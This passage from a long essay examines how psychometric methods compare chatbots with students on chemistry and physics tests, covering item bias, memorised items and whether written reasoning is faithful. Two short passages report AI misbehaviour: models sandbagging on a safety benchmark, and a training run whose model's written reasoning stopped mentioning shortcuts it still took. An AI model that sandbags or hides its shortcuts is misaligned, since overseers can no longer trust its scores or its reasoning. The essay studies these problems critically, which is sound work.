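Zeinfeld and colleagues checked how many of these could be false alarms by building 50 placebo datasets for each test, with randomly chosen people in place of the chatbots. Mantel-Haenszel still flagged many items once or twice, and several in 8–10% of the datasets. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam but flagged chemistry items 5, 9 and 10 in more than 10% of the datasets. Success on these items barely correlated with students' scores on the rest of the test (0.11, 0.08 and 0.04). Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend logistic regression, applied only to items whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.20. This filter removes item 5 from the chemistry list.

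Two chemistry experts then tried to explain the flagged chemistry items.

| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Experts' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Favours chatbots* | | | |
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots avoided the misconception that table salt consists of atoms |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | They kept track of amount, volume and concentration through several stages |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | They applied conservation of matter to the whole system, not just the metal |
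| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | They followed the rules for oxidation states and electron transfer |
| *Favours students* | | | |
| 5 | 92.1% | 80.2% | None (removed by the filter) |
| 6 and 7 | 91.8% and 96.8% | 47.9% and 66.7% | Chatbots struggled with diagrams of solutions, such as ones that leave out the water molecules |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | They missed that a stated gas volume applies only to gases, or slipped in a long calculation |
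| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | They missed why "the same conditions" lets gas volumes stand in for moles |
| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% | None |

*Chemistry items flagged by logistic regression, from Zeinfeld and colleagues.*

### Two tables with opposite directions

Zeinfeld and colleagues found that the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged all 20 items that logistic regression flagged across the two tests. But every one of these items that favors chatbots in their logistic regression table favors people in their Mantel-Haenszel table, and vice versa.

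The raw success rates agree with logistic regression but contradict all 17 chemistry labels in the Mantel-Haenszel table. For example, the table labels item 6 as favouring chatbots, although 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs got it right. It labels item 16 as favouring students, although 43% of students and 92% of chatbot runs got it right.

Matching can reverse a raw difference when the groups differ greatly in ability, but these groups did not. Across the 22 items, the students averaged 71% correct and the chatbots 76%. Since the chatbots did a little better overall, matching should make their deficit on item 6 slightly larger. The most likely explanation is that someone reversed the labels, perhaps by entering people as the focal group in the Mantel-Haenszel program.

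Zeinfeld and colleagues instead treat the conflict as a real disagreement between the methods and cite it as a reason for running the placebo test. Their example is chemistry item 1, which is not on their logistic regression list. If the labels are reversed, the two methods agree on the direction of every item they both flagged. In that case, the placebo results would still favour logistic regression, but a teacher who used the Mantel-Haenszel table to choose chatbot-resistant questions would pick the ones chatbots are best at.

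Item 20 is missing from both lists, although every chatbot run got it right and only 55% of students did. When a group never gets an item wrong, the estimated log odds ratio is infinite, so the programs may have failed to return a usable value for one of the largest differences on the test.

### Runs that aren't students

The study's biggest weakness is that 20 runs of one chatbot are not equivalent to 20 students. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports that when a language model answered a questionnaire repeatedly in the role of each of 200 fictional people, its answers varied only about a third as much as a Rasch model fitted to real people's answers implied.

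As a rough check, we can treat each chatbot as a single respondent. The chatbots' success rate on item 12 is then equivalent to about five right answers out of six. At least five of six randomly chosen students would answer this item correctly about 18% of the time, so the chatbots' advantage could easily be luck. On item 6, the chatbots' success rate is equivalent to three out of six. Three or fewer of six randomly chosen students would answer that item correctly only about 1% of the time, so this difference is much harder to attribute to luck.

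The placebo test doesn't address the problem, because it replaced the chatbots with separate people. A better placebo test would be to pick six students at random, copy each one's answers 20 times with a few small changes, and count how many items the method flags. It would probably flag many more than it did in the original placebo test.

The six chatbots also fell into two ability clusters, with the older versions well below the newer ones. A pooled success rate of 46% on item 14 could mean that every chatbot succeeds about half the time, or that one generation nearly always succeeds and the other nearly always fails, and the two cases would need different explanations. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may have weakened the matching, and they also checked their method on the older chatbots alone.

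Matching models with students becomes harder as the models improve. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a finding that strong models reach the 95th to 99th percentile of US students on national tests of mathematics and reading. On a test with 931 students, the top 5% is fewer than 50 people. A model that answers everything correctly can only be matched with students who do the same, which leaves no wrong answers to analyze. Newer models have replaced all six of these chatbots, so the particular items they struggled with are mostly of historical interest.

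The questions, or very similar ones, may also have been in some chatbots' training data. Zeinfeld and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the newer versions' high scores. It could also explain the results for an item such as 17, which the chatbots almost never missed.

### Explaining an item after seeing the result

The experts knew which group each item favoured before they tried to explain why. They said that long calculations put chatbots at a disadvantage on items 14 and 15, where an early error can spoil later steps. They also described item 16 as a sequence of stages, but there they praised the chatbots for keeping track of the quantities. Both explanations could be true, since the calculations may differ in other ways, but the experts couldn't have predicted which group an item would favour just from knowing that it had several steps.

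The experts also described how the chatbots reasoned and suggested that students often notice and correct inconsistencies in their own work, but the data for both groups were only answers to multiple-choice questions. Asking the chatbots for just a list of answers may have hurt some of them on the long calculations, if it discouraged them from writing out the steps, which students can do on scrap paper.

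The experts also did not look at items without DIF. If chatbots do worse on items 6 and 7 because of the diagrams, they should generally do worse on other items with diagrams and better on items without them. Checking this requires data on the unflagged items too.

A larger study with some of the same researchers makes this comparison. Yacobson, Schleifer and Bar-Dov report on 120 multiple-choice questions from a national chemistry exam in Hebrew, which more than 139,000 students had taken. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all did significantly worse than the students. In a regression across the questions, visual elements and multi-step reasoning lowered the chatbots' scores. This makes the experts' explanations more believable for the three older chatbots, but it doesn't show that the newer ones had the same weaknesses.

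Hebrew wording may also explain the results on items 14 and 15. The 22-item test was practice for the same kind of exam, so it was probably in Hebrew as well. Dhar and colleagues found that translation alone can make an item much harder for a model relative to other items. The failure to grasp "linguistic nuance" that the experts described may have been a weakness in Hebrew, which an English version of the test would avoid.

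Experts often find DIF hard to explain even when both groups are human. Maeda and Lu note that reviews of flagged items often give confusing or inconclusive results. In *Flip it*, Koskey, May and colleagues (2023) had an expert panel review 30 middle-school mathematics items for possible bias before anyone had DIF results, and the item writers revised 15 of them. Koskey and colleagues then compared suburban students with rural and urban ones. Six of the 15 revised items had DIF, as did five of the 15 unrevised items.

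Those numbers are discouraging, although the revisions may have removed DIF from some of the items the panel had rightly suspected. Asking experts for predictions before they see the results is still a good way to compare people with chatbots. The experts could read all 22 chemistry items and write down which ones should favour chatbots and why.

In *Assessment Design in the AI Era*, a March 2026 preprint, Zeinfeld and colleagues wrote that their results "provide a robust framework" for understanding where people and chatbots diverge. In the version published in June, they wrote only that DIF "may provide" a framework, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

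### Detecting chatbots from their answer patterns

Earlier researchers used the same kind of data to detect cheating. They used person-fit statistics to find respondents whose answers fit the human pattern badly, rather than looking for items that behave differently for chatbots.

One of the simplest statistics counts the pairs of items in which a respondent gets the harder item right and the easier one wrong. On the chemistry test, most students find item 6 easy and item 16 hard, so a chatbot that gets item 16 right and item 6 wrong adds one to its count. Most respondents have some of these reversals, but one with far more than others with the same score looks suspicious.

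In *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*, Sorenson and Hanson (2024) tested this idea on 20 university exams. According to Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used*, they gave ChatGPT nearly 1,000 questions. Its overall scores were indistinguishable from students', but it always got certain questions right and certain others wrong. On some attempts it missed every easier question and got every hard one right.

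Ordinary misfit statistics were not enough to distinguish ChatGPT from students, so Sorenson and Hanson fixed the ability scale using questions that most respondents answered correctly and refitted the Rasch model. This made ChatGPT much easier to distinguish. With a threshold that caught every set of ChatGPT answers, the method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of students on most of the exams.

In the university's announcement, Hanson described the false positive rate as almost zero, but the published figure allows for a much higher rate. If 10 students in a class of 200 had used ChatGPT and the false positive rate was 10%, the method would flag all 10 along with 19 honest students. A flag might justify a closer look at a student the teacher already suspected, but not an accusation.

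That study included only one chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5, which is now out of date. In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran each chatbot 20 times and used two tests, the chemistry test from Zeinfeld and colleagues' study and a set of 20 questions from an entrance exam. When a chatbot made up 5% of the respondents, its answers fitted the human pattern significantly worse than people's answers did. This held for every chatbot on both tests, with all four statistics they tried.

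These are differences between groups, and Strugatski and Alexandron do not report how many individual chatbot papers a teacher would catch. They also treat the 20 runs as independent respondents in their significance tests. The three chatbots differed from one another too, so a detector tuned to one might work less well on another.

The method got worse as cheating became more common. When chatbots made up 25% of the respondents, most of the differences were no longer significant. The method estimates how easy each item is from everyone's answers, so with enough chatbots in the data, their answers shift the estimates used for comparison. A teacher could avoid this by taking the difficulties from an earlier exam that students took under supervision.

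*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses person-fit to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. On a safety test called HarmBench, the statistic detected models that sandbagged only on selected items but largely missed those that sandbagged on every item, because a model that fails at the same rate throughout the test resembles a less able model. A chatbot with the whole answer key poses the same problem, since it resembles a more able chatbot.

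A poor fit can also suggest that a respondent arrived at the answers differently from most students, but not that the respondent skipped the reasoning. Strugatski and Alexandron warn that a student with a learning disability may have an unusual pattern of answers for legitimate reasons.

### Who used the practice

Zeinfeld and colleagues did not code their items for scientific practices, but some of the flagged items seem to involve them. Items 6 and 7 ask respondents to interpret models of solutions, and item 16 requires some use of mathematics. These items do not establish that students are better at using models or that chatbots are better at using mathematics.

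Neither conclusion follows from the DIF. The chatbots may have missed item 6 because they couldn't make out the diagram, while many students may have remembered a similar diagram from class. On item 16, a chatbot might have worked through the stages or recognised a standard exercise. Some students who got it wrong may have reasoned correctly about every stage but made an arithmetic mistake.

The comparison between trained and untrained students is easier to interpret because the school decides how the groups will differ. People and chatbots differ in many ways at once, including eyesight, memory, arithmetic and language. The earlier formula for DIF then needs a term for each secondary ability:

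DIF ≈ a₂D₂ + a₃D₃ + a₄D₄ + …

The total does not show which term produced it, and the terms can cancel out. If chatbots gain one logit on an item from better recall and lose one logit from trouble with its diagram, the item will show no DIF.

The absence of DIF in an item is therefore not evidence that people and chatbots answered it in the same way. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines models built to imitate particular people. It argues that people and models may give similar responses from different internal representations, so a claim that their scores are comparable needs evidence about how they produced the answers.

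When an item has DIF, a researcher can test one explanation at a time. For item 6, the researcher could give people and chatbots a second version that describes the diagram in words. If the chatbots' deficit remained, weakness in using models would become a more plausible explanation. If it disappeared, the diagram was probably the obstacle, but the chatbots might be answering the second version by interpreting the model or only by recognising a familiar description from a textbook.

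## Right answers reached without the intended reasoning

Test developers have some grounds for thinking that few students get far just by recognising textbook examples. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The item asks for a scientific practice.
2. Respondents of this kind rarely succeed without using the practice.
3. A right answer is therefore evidence that the respondent used it.

Coders can check the first premise by reading the item, and it holds no matter who takes the test. Whether the second premise holds depends on the respondents, and most of the argument relies on it.

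Developers support the second premise by interviewing students and by writing wrong options that appeal to students who don't understand the topic. Even then, the premise sometimes fails, as the false positives on the FCI show. This support also covers only human test-takers. A chatbot has been trained on far more text than any student has read, may not choose the same wrong options, and belongs to a population that the developers never studied.

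### How much a right answer is worth

Suppose students who use a scientific practice on an item get it right 80% of the time, and students who don't use it get it right 25% of the time. A right answer multiplies the odds that a student used the practice by 0.80 / 0.25 = 3.2. Now suppose AI models get the item right 90% of the time with the practice and 85% of the time without it, because they can find the answer in other ways. A right answer multiplies the odds that a model used the practice by only 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06.

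| Respondents | Success with the practice | Success without it | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the practice after a right answer, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 76% |
| AI models | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |

The models do better on the item than the students, but their right answers are almost no evidence that they use the practice. Even ten right answers in a row would multiply the odds that a model uses it by only about 1.8. That figure assumes the items are independent, which is doubtful if the same alternative route works on all of them.

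An item response model can't show which case applies, because it uses only the overall rate of success:

P(right) = πh + (1 − π)m

Here π is the share of respondents who use the practice, h is their chance of success, and m is the chance for everyone else. The overall success rate is 87.5% if half the AI models use the practice, with h = 0.90 and m = 0.85. It is also 87.5% if 95% of them use it, with h = 0.90 and m = 0.40. Models that use the practice give 51% of the right answers in the first case and 98% in the second. Plotting success against ability gives a curve instead of a single rate, but each point on the curve depends on the same three unknowns.

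With several items, an analyst could sort respondents into two classes using the DINA model, whose parameters 1 − s and g play the same roles as h and m. But the sorting depends on differences in success rates, and 0.90 and 0.85 differ very little. If two clear classes appeared among AI models, they could just as well be large and small models.

*Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) comes close to measuring h and m directly. It compares models' answers about videos of physical scenes with their results on five subtests of the perception and physics that the answers should require. On two of the benchmarks, models that passed all the subtests were hardly more accurate than the others, and sometimes less accurate. Most right answers came from cases in which the model had passed only three or four subtests. Models may often succeed without the supposed prerequisites, or the subtests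 may measure them poorly, since errors in a subtest would shrink the difference in accuracy between passing and failing it.

### Items that were in the training data

The simplest way to answer an item correctly without the intended reasoning is to have seen it before. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for items from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and had an AI model judge whether each item appeared there exactly or almost exactly. They found 47% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, online. The true share may well be higher, because in a check the automated search missed many items that human annotators had found.

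Models tended to score higher on items that were online, as we would expect if they had memorised some of the answers. However, the comparison was observational, and items that people copy from site to site may be easier because they cover better-known facts.

Physics inventories have the same problem. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, tested GPT-4o on inventories from PhysPort, a website for physics teachers, and could not rule out that it had been trained on some of them. They thought it unlikely that the model had connected the questions with the answers, because researchers usually publish the answer keys separately. This argument is weaker for the FCI, because its questions and key have been online for decades.

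Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided the problem by using a test that had never been online. The test has 21 items on relative motion, many with hand-drawn pictures. The researchers gave each item to three models 30 times and compared the results with those of 267 first-year physics students.

| Respondents | Mean accuracy | Items always right | Items right less than half the time |
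|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning turned off | 73.3% | 10 | 5 |
| Students | 61.5% | 0 | 7 |

*Results on the unpublished inventory, from Tufino and colleagues.*

With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2 scored 85–86%, so models can do well on a concept inventory without having seen the items. But the physics was standard textbook material, and the models had probably trained on many similar problems. A model can't answer new items from memorised answers, but it may still solve them by matching them to a familiar type of problem.

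### Cues in the answer options

The options of a multiple-choice item can also give the answer away. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, had 12 language models answer items from three benchmarks using only the options. Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 56% right on ARC, a set of school science questions on which guessing would give about 25%.

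Models did much better on ARC when they had the question, so they weren't relying only on the answer options. But on a set of graduate-level questions, a few models that answered without step-by-step reasoning did almost as well without the question as with it. For those models, a right answer is very weak evidence that they used the question.

Some of the models' explanations describe crude tricks. In one item, the task is to choose what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

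More often, the models used knowledge of the subject to rule out false options or to try to work out the missing question. When a model guessed at the missing ARC question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. The models may have seen some of the items in training, but none of the guesses matched the original wording exactly.

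Answer options can also mislead a model. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering improved substantially when the options were removed from a test about what characters in a story believe. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. When the reasoning models failed, they had often tried to justify the options they were given instead of working through the story. The same format can therefore raise one model's score and lower another's without either model being any better at the task.

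### Items that change slightly

A model may also respond to the familiar form of a problem. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) gives an example from special relativity. The Lorentz transformation converts one observer's measurements of position and time into those of another observer in relative motion, and the inverse transformation converts them back. On a problem that required the inverse, early models consistently used the standard transformation, probably because it appears far more often in physics texts. They would have looked competent on a problem that required the standard one.

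Tufino and colleagues found that changing a single word in an item could greatly change a model's accuracy. The English translation of their first item used "comoving" to describe a reference frame attached to an object, and GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer in 97% of runs. When they replaced the word with "attached", GPT-5.2 chose the right answer in 80% of runs. Both Gemini models were right every time with either wording.

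The item's wording partly explains GPT-5.2's wrong answers, because "comoving" has a specialised meaning in relativity that the original Italian lacked. The errors are therefore not clear evidence of bad reasoning. But the one-word change took the model from almost always wrong to mostly right on the same physics, and a score from either version alone would have been misleading.

Two other items on the test ask about the surface of the liquid in a container sliding down a slope, one without friction and one with it. The Gemini models were always right about the frictionless slope, but with friction Flash was right 57% of the time and Pro 33%. A right answer to the frictionless item was therefore poor evidence that a model could answer the one with friction. Tufino and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the picture, so the results don't show that the models had merely recognised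 the frictionless case.

### Why human misunderstandings make tests work

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a short test can be enough for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a few examples to find the mistake.

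Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only with the correct interpretation. A keystone also works for AI models if they have the same set of interpretations as people. If they don't, a model might answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept, which the paper calls potemkin understanding.

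The argument is good, but it is an overstatement to say that tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. A model could have a misunderstanding that no human has had, and the test would still detect it if it led to a wrong answer on one of the keystone questions. The test fails only if some non-human misunderstanding produces right answers to all of them.

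To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. Their failure rates, which the paper calls "potemkin rates", were 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for generating new ones and 0.40 for editing existing ones. The researchers doubled the error rate for classification so that guessing would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples.

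A bigger problem is that no people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, and they give examples of mistakes such a person wouldn't make. But the three physics graduate students who couldn't draw the forces between two vehicles could almost certainly have recited Newton's third law. If people also define concepts better than they use them, a definition isn't a keystone for people, and some of the errors aren't peculiar to AI.

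Their consistency check is harder to explain away. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate session. On a scale where 0 means the model always agreed with itself and 1 means it did no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.03. A person who understands a concept is unlikely to reject their own examples as often as GPT-4o did. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the argument about keystones doesn't depend on them.

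### Testing the argument on physics inventories

Concept inventories are a good place to test the argument because their wrong options represent human misunderstandings. They can be used to check whether AI models make different mistakes from students, and whether this difference allows the models to succeed without understanding the physics.

Models and students make different mistakes. Tufino and colleagues' data include 20 cases in which a model got an item wrong at least once. In seven of them, the model's most common wrong answer matched the students', which is roughly what chance would produce. In ten cases, a model chose the same wrong option in more than a quarter of its runs, and that option was never the one students chose most often.

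Tufino and colleagues also note that the models' wrong answers were concentrated on one option, while the students' were spread out. This is weaker evidence, because 30 runs of one model are not the same as 30 different students.

Many of the models' errors came from misreading pictures. In one item, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat travels along it, and respondents compare the drone's speed as seen from the boat with its speed as seen from a bridge. About 85% of students answered correctly, but GPT-5.2 was wrong in all 30 runs. It described the drone as moving partly along the river and then applied the correct physics to that mistaken description.

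It is less clear that models get items right without understanding them. Tufino and colleagues coded every response, including the right ones, for errors in describing the picture, in the physics and in choosing a final answer. On the frictionless slope, Flash described the picture incorrectly in 23 of 30 responses and Pro in 25 of 30, but all 60 answers were right because the mistake concerned one of the wrong options. The 48 right answers with incorrect descriptions are false positives for interpreting the picture, but not for the physics.

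Right answers with faulty physics were rare. In the clearest case, on the slope with friction, GPT-5.2 concluded that the liquid's surface would be steeper than the slope, which is impossible, then misread the options and chose the correct one. Gemini 3 Flash made essentially no physics errors. Students may do worse, since more than half of mid-scoring students had false positives on some FCI questions. The models make unusual errors, but there is little sign on this test that those errors led to right answers, at least if the models' written physics fairly reflects how they reached their answers.

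An older study, *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations* (2024), found more errors in the final choice. On the BEMA, the letter ChatGPT-4 gave did not match the content of its answer in 26.8% of responses. On one item, the chatbot always reasoned to the right content and then chose the wrong letter. On another, it mostly chose the correct letter by mistake, and scoring the content instead of the letter lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points.

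These results provide little evidence about scientific practices, since inventories rarely test them. Kortemeyer and colleagues make the same point about their own study, in which GPT-4o outperformed the average post-instruction student in every subject except laboratory skills. That exception is relevant because laboratory tests involve handling data and measurement uncertainty, which are closer to scientific practices than what most inventory items test. But GPT-4o also did worse on items that required interpreting images, which might explain some of its weaker performance on laboratory skills.

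### Altered items in place of interviews

Researchers can't simply interview a model as they would a student, but they can give it as many versions of an item as they like. Because small changes in wording can affect models' answers, Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include the same question in several phrasings, which human exams rarely do.

Rephrasing tests whether a model's success is robust. To find out whether it uses a practice, a researcher needs a change that should alter the answer. In the invented example, models succeed 90% of the time with the practice and 85% without it. Suppose a second version changes the sensor readings so that they support a different claim. Models that argue from the readings still succeed 90% of the time, but models that rely on the familiar form of the item now succeed only 20% of the time. If results on the two versions are independent within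 each group, getting both right multiplies the odds of the practice by

(0.90 × 0.90) / (0.85 × 0.20) ≈ 4.8

This is much better than 1.06. Sühr and colleagues borrow a phrase from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted tests to put a theory in "grave danger". The altered item does that to the claim that the model argues from evidence, whereas the model would have scored high on the original item whether or not the claim was true.

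A wrong answer to the altered version would still be ambiguous, because the new readings might be harder to interpret. A third version that changes only irrelevant details, such as the colour of the carts, would help. A model that fails both altered versions is probably sensitive to any change, while one that fails only when the readings change probably wasn't using them properly.

Altering an item can also damage it. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has extra wrong options written by AI models. According to the *BenchMarker* study, this left some items with implausible options and others with more than one correct answer. Someone would have to check each new version as carefully as the original, ideally by giving it to people as well.

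### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, much as a student does in a think-aloud interview, but even a plausible explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. A student may also justify an answer after guessing it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models answered psychological tests about lies, jokes and misunderstandings almost perfectly, with appropriate reasoning for nearly every answer, but this doesn't establish that the models used that reasoning to reach their answers.

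Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked their models' explanations in three ways before relying on them. The models usually gave the same answer whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its explanation more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted cues in the options, such as duplicates, the models mentioned those cues in their explanations.

The third check is the most useful because the researchers knew what was likely to have influenced the answer. An explanation made up afterwards could easily pass the other two checks. But a duplicated option is conspicuous, and a model's explanation that includes it might still omit a subtler influence. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger therefore treat the explanations as "soft evidence". Tufino and colleagues likewise say that their coding describes the text the models produced, not what happened inside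 them.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while shortcut-related words in its reasoning fell by 61% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

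In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the amount of shortcut-related wording stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the result as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning.

If the 26% rise fairly measures the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The written reasoning still revealed most of the shortcuts, so it remained useful for finding them, but it was much worse evidence that there weren't any. A researcher who relied on the 61% drop would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

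Google didn't use this small run for any product, and it concerned shortcuts during training, not answers to science tests. Still, the share of unmentioned shortcuts was 11.2% even at the start. Test developers usually don't know what pressures a company's training put on a model's reasoning, so they can't assume the share is low for the model they are testing.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal computation could test its reasoning more directly. They could run an argument item twice with different sensor readings, copy the internal signals that represent the readings from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the readings helped cause the answer, whatever explanation the model wrote.

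This would be better evidence than a log of which students opened the readings, because it tests whether the information affected the answer. It wouldn't show whether the model argued from the evidence, because a rule that links one pattern of readings to one claim would also respond to the change. The researcher would need to repeat the test with unfamiliar patterns and decide in advance what kind of computation counts as arguing.

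Outside researchers often can't do this with commercial models, and their results may not stay relevant for long. Google released the version of Gemini 3 Pro that Tufino and colleagues tested, then withdrew it less than four months later.

### When a different route is good enough

Someone who trusts AI test scores can reply that a different method isn't necessarily worse. A student who solves a collision problem using conservation of momentum instead of drawing the forces hasn't cheated. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger make a similar point about the models that worked out the missing question from the answer options. That takes knowledge and inference, perhaps more than answering the original item.

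This is a good reply for some uses of a score. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of another sample from the same exam right. A company that wants a model to answer more questions of that kind doesn't need to know how the model answers them.

The process matters more when someone uses the score to predict performance on a different kind of task. A laboratory might want to know whether a model can draw conclusions from new experiments, which offer no options to compare and may produce results that look nothing like a textbook problem. A model that recognises familiar problems could score as well on the test as one that argues from the data, but do much worse in the laboratory.

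Flawed reasoning behind a right answer also matters when people rely on the explanation. A student who asked GPT-5.2 about the slope with friction might have received the right answer with an impossible account of the liquid's surface. That account would be harmless on a test that scores only the answer, but in tutoring it could teach the student a new misconception.

Right answers reached without the intended reasoning still don't show that a model can argue from evidence. A developer who cares mainly about performance, though, can deal with this by varying the items in the ways the intended work will vary. If the model will have to interpret readings from unfamiliar instruments, the test should include such readings, and a method that keeps producing right answers on them may be good enough.
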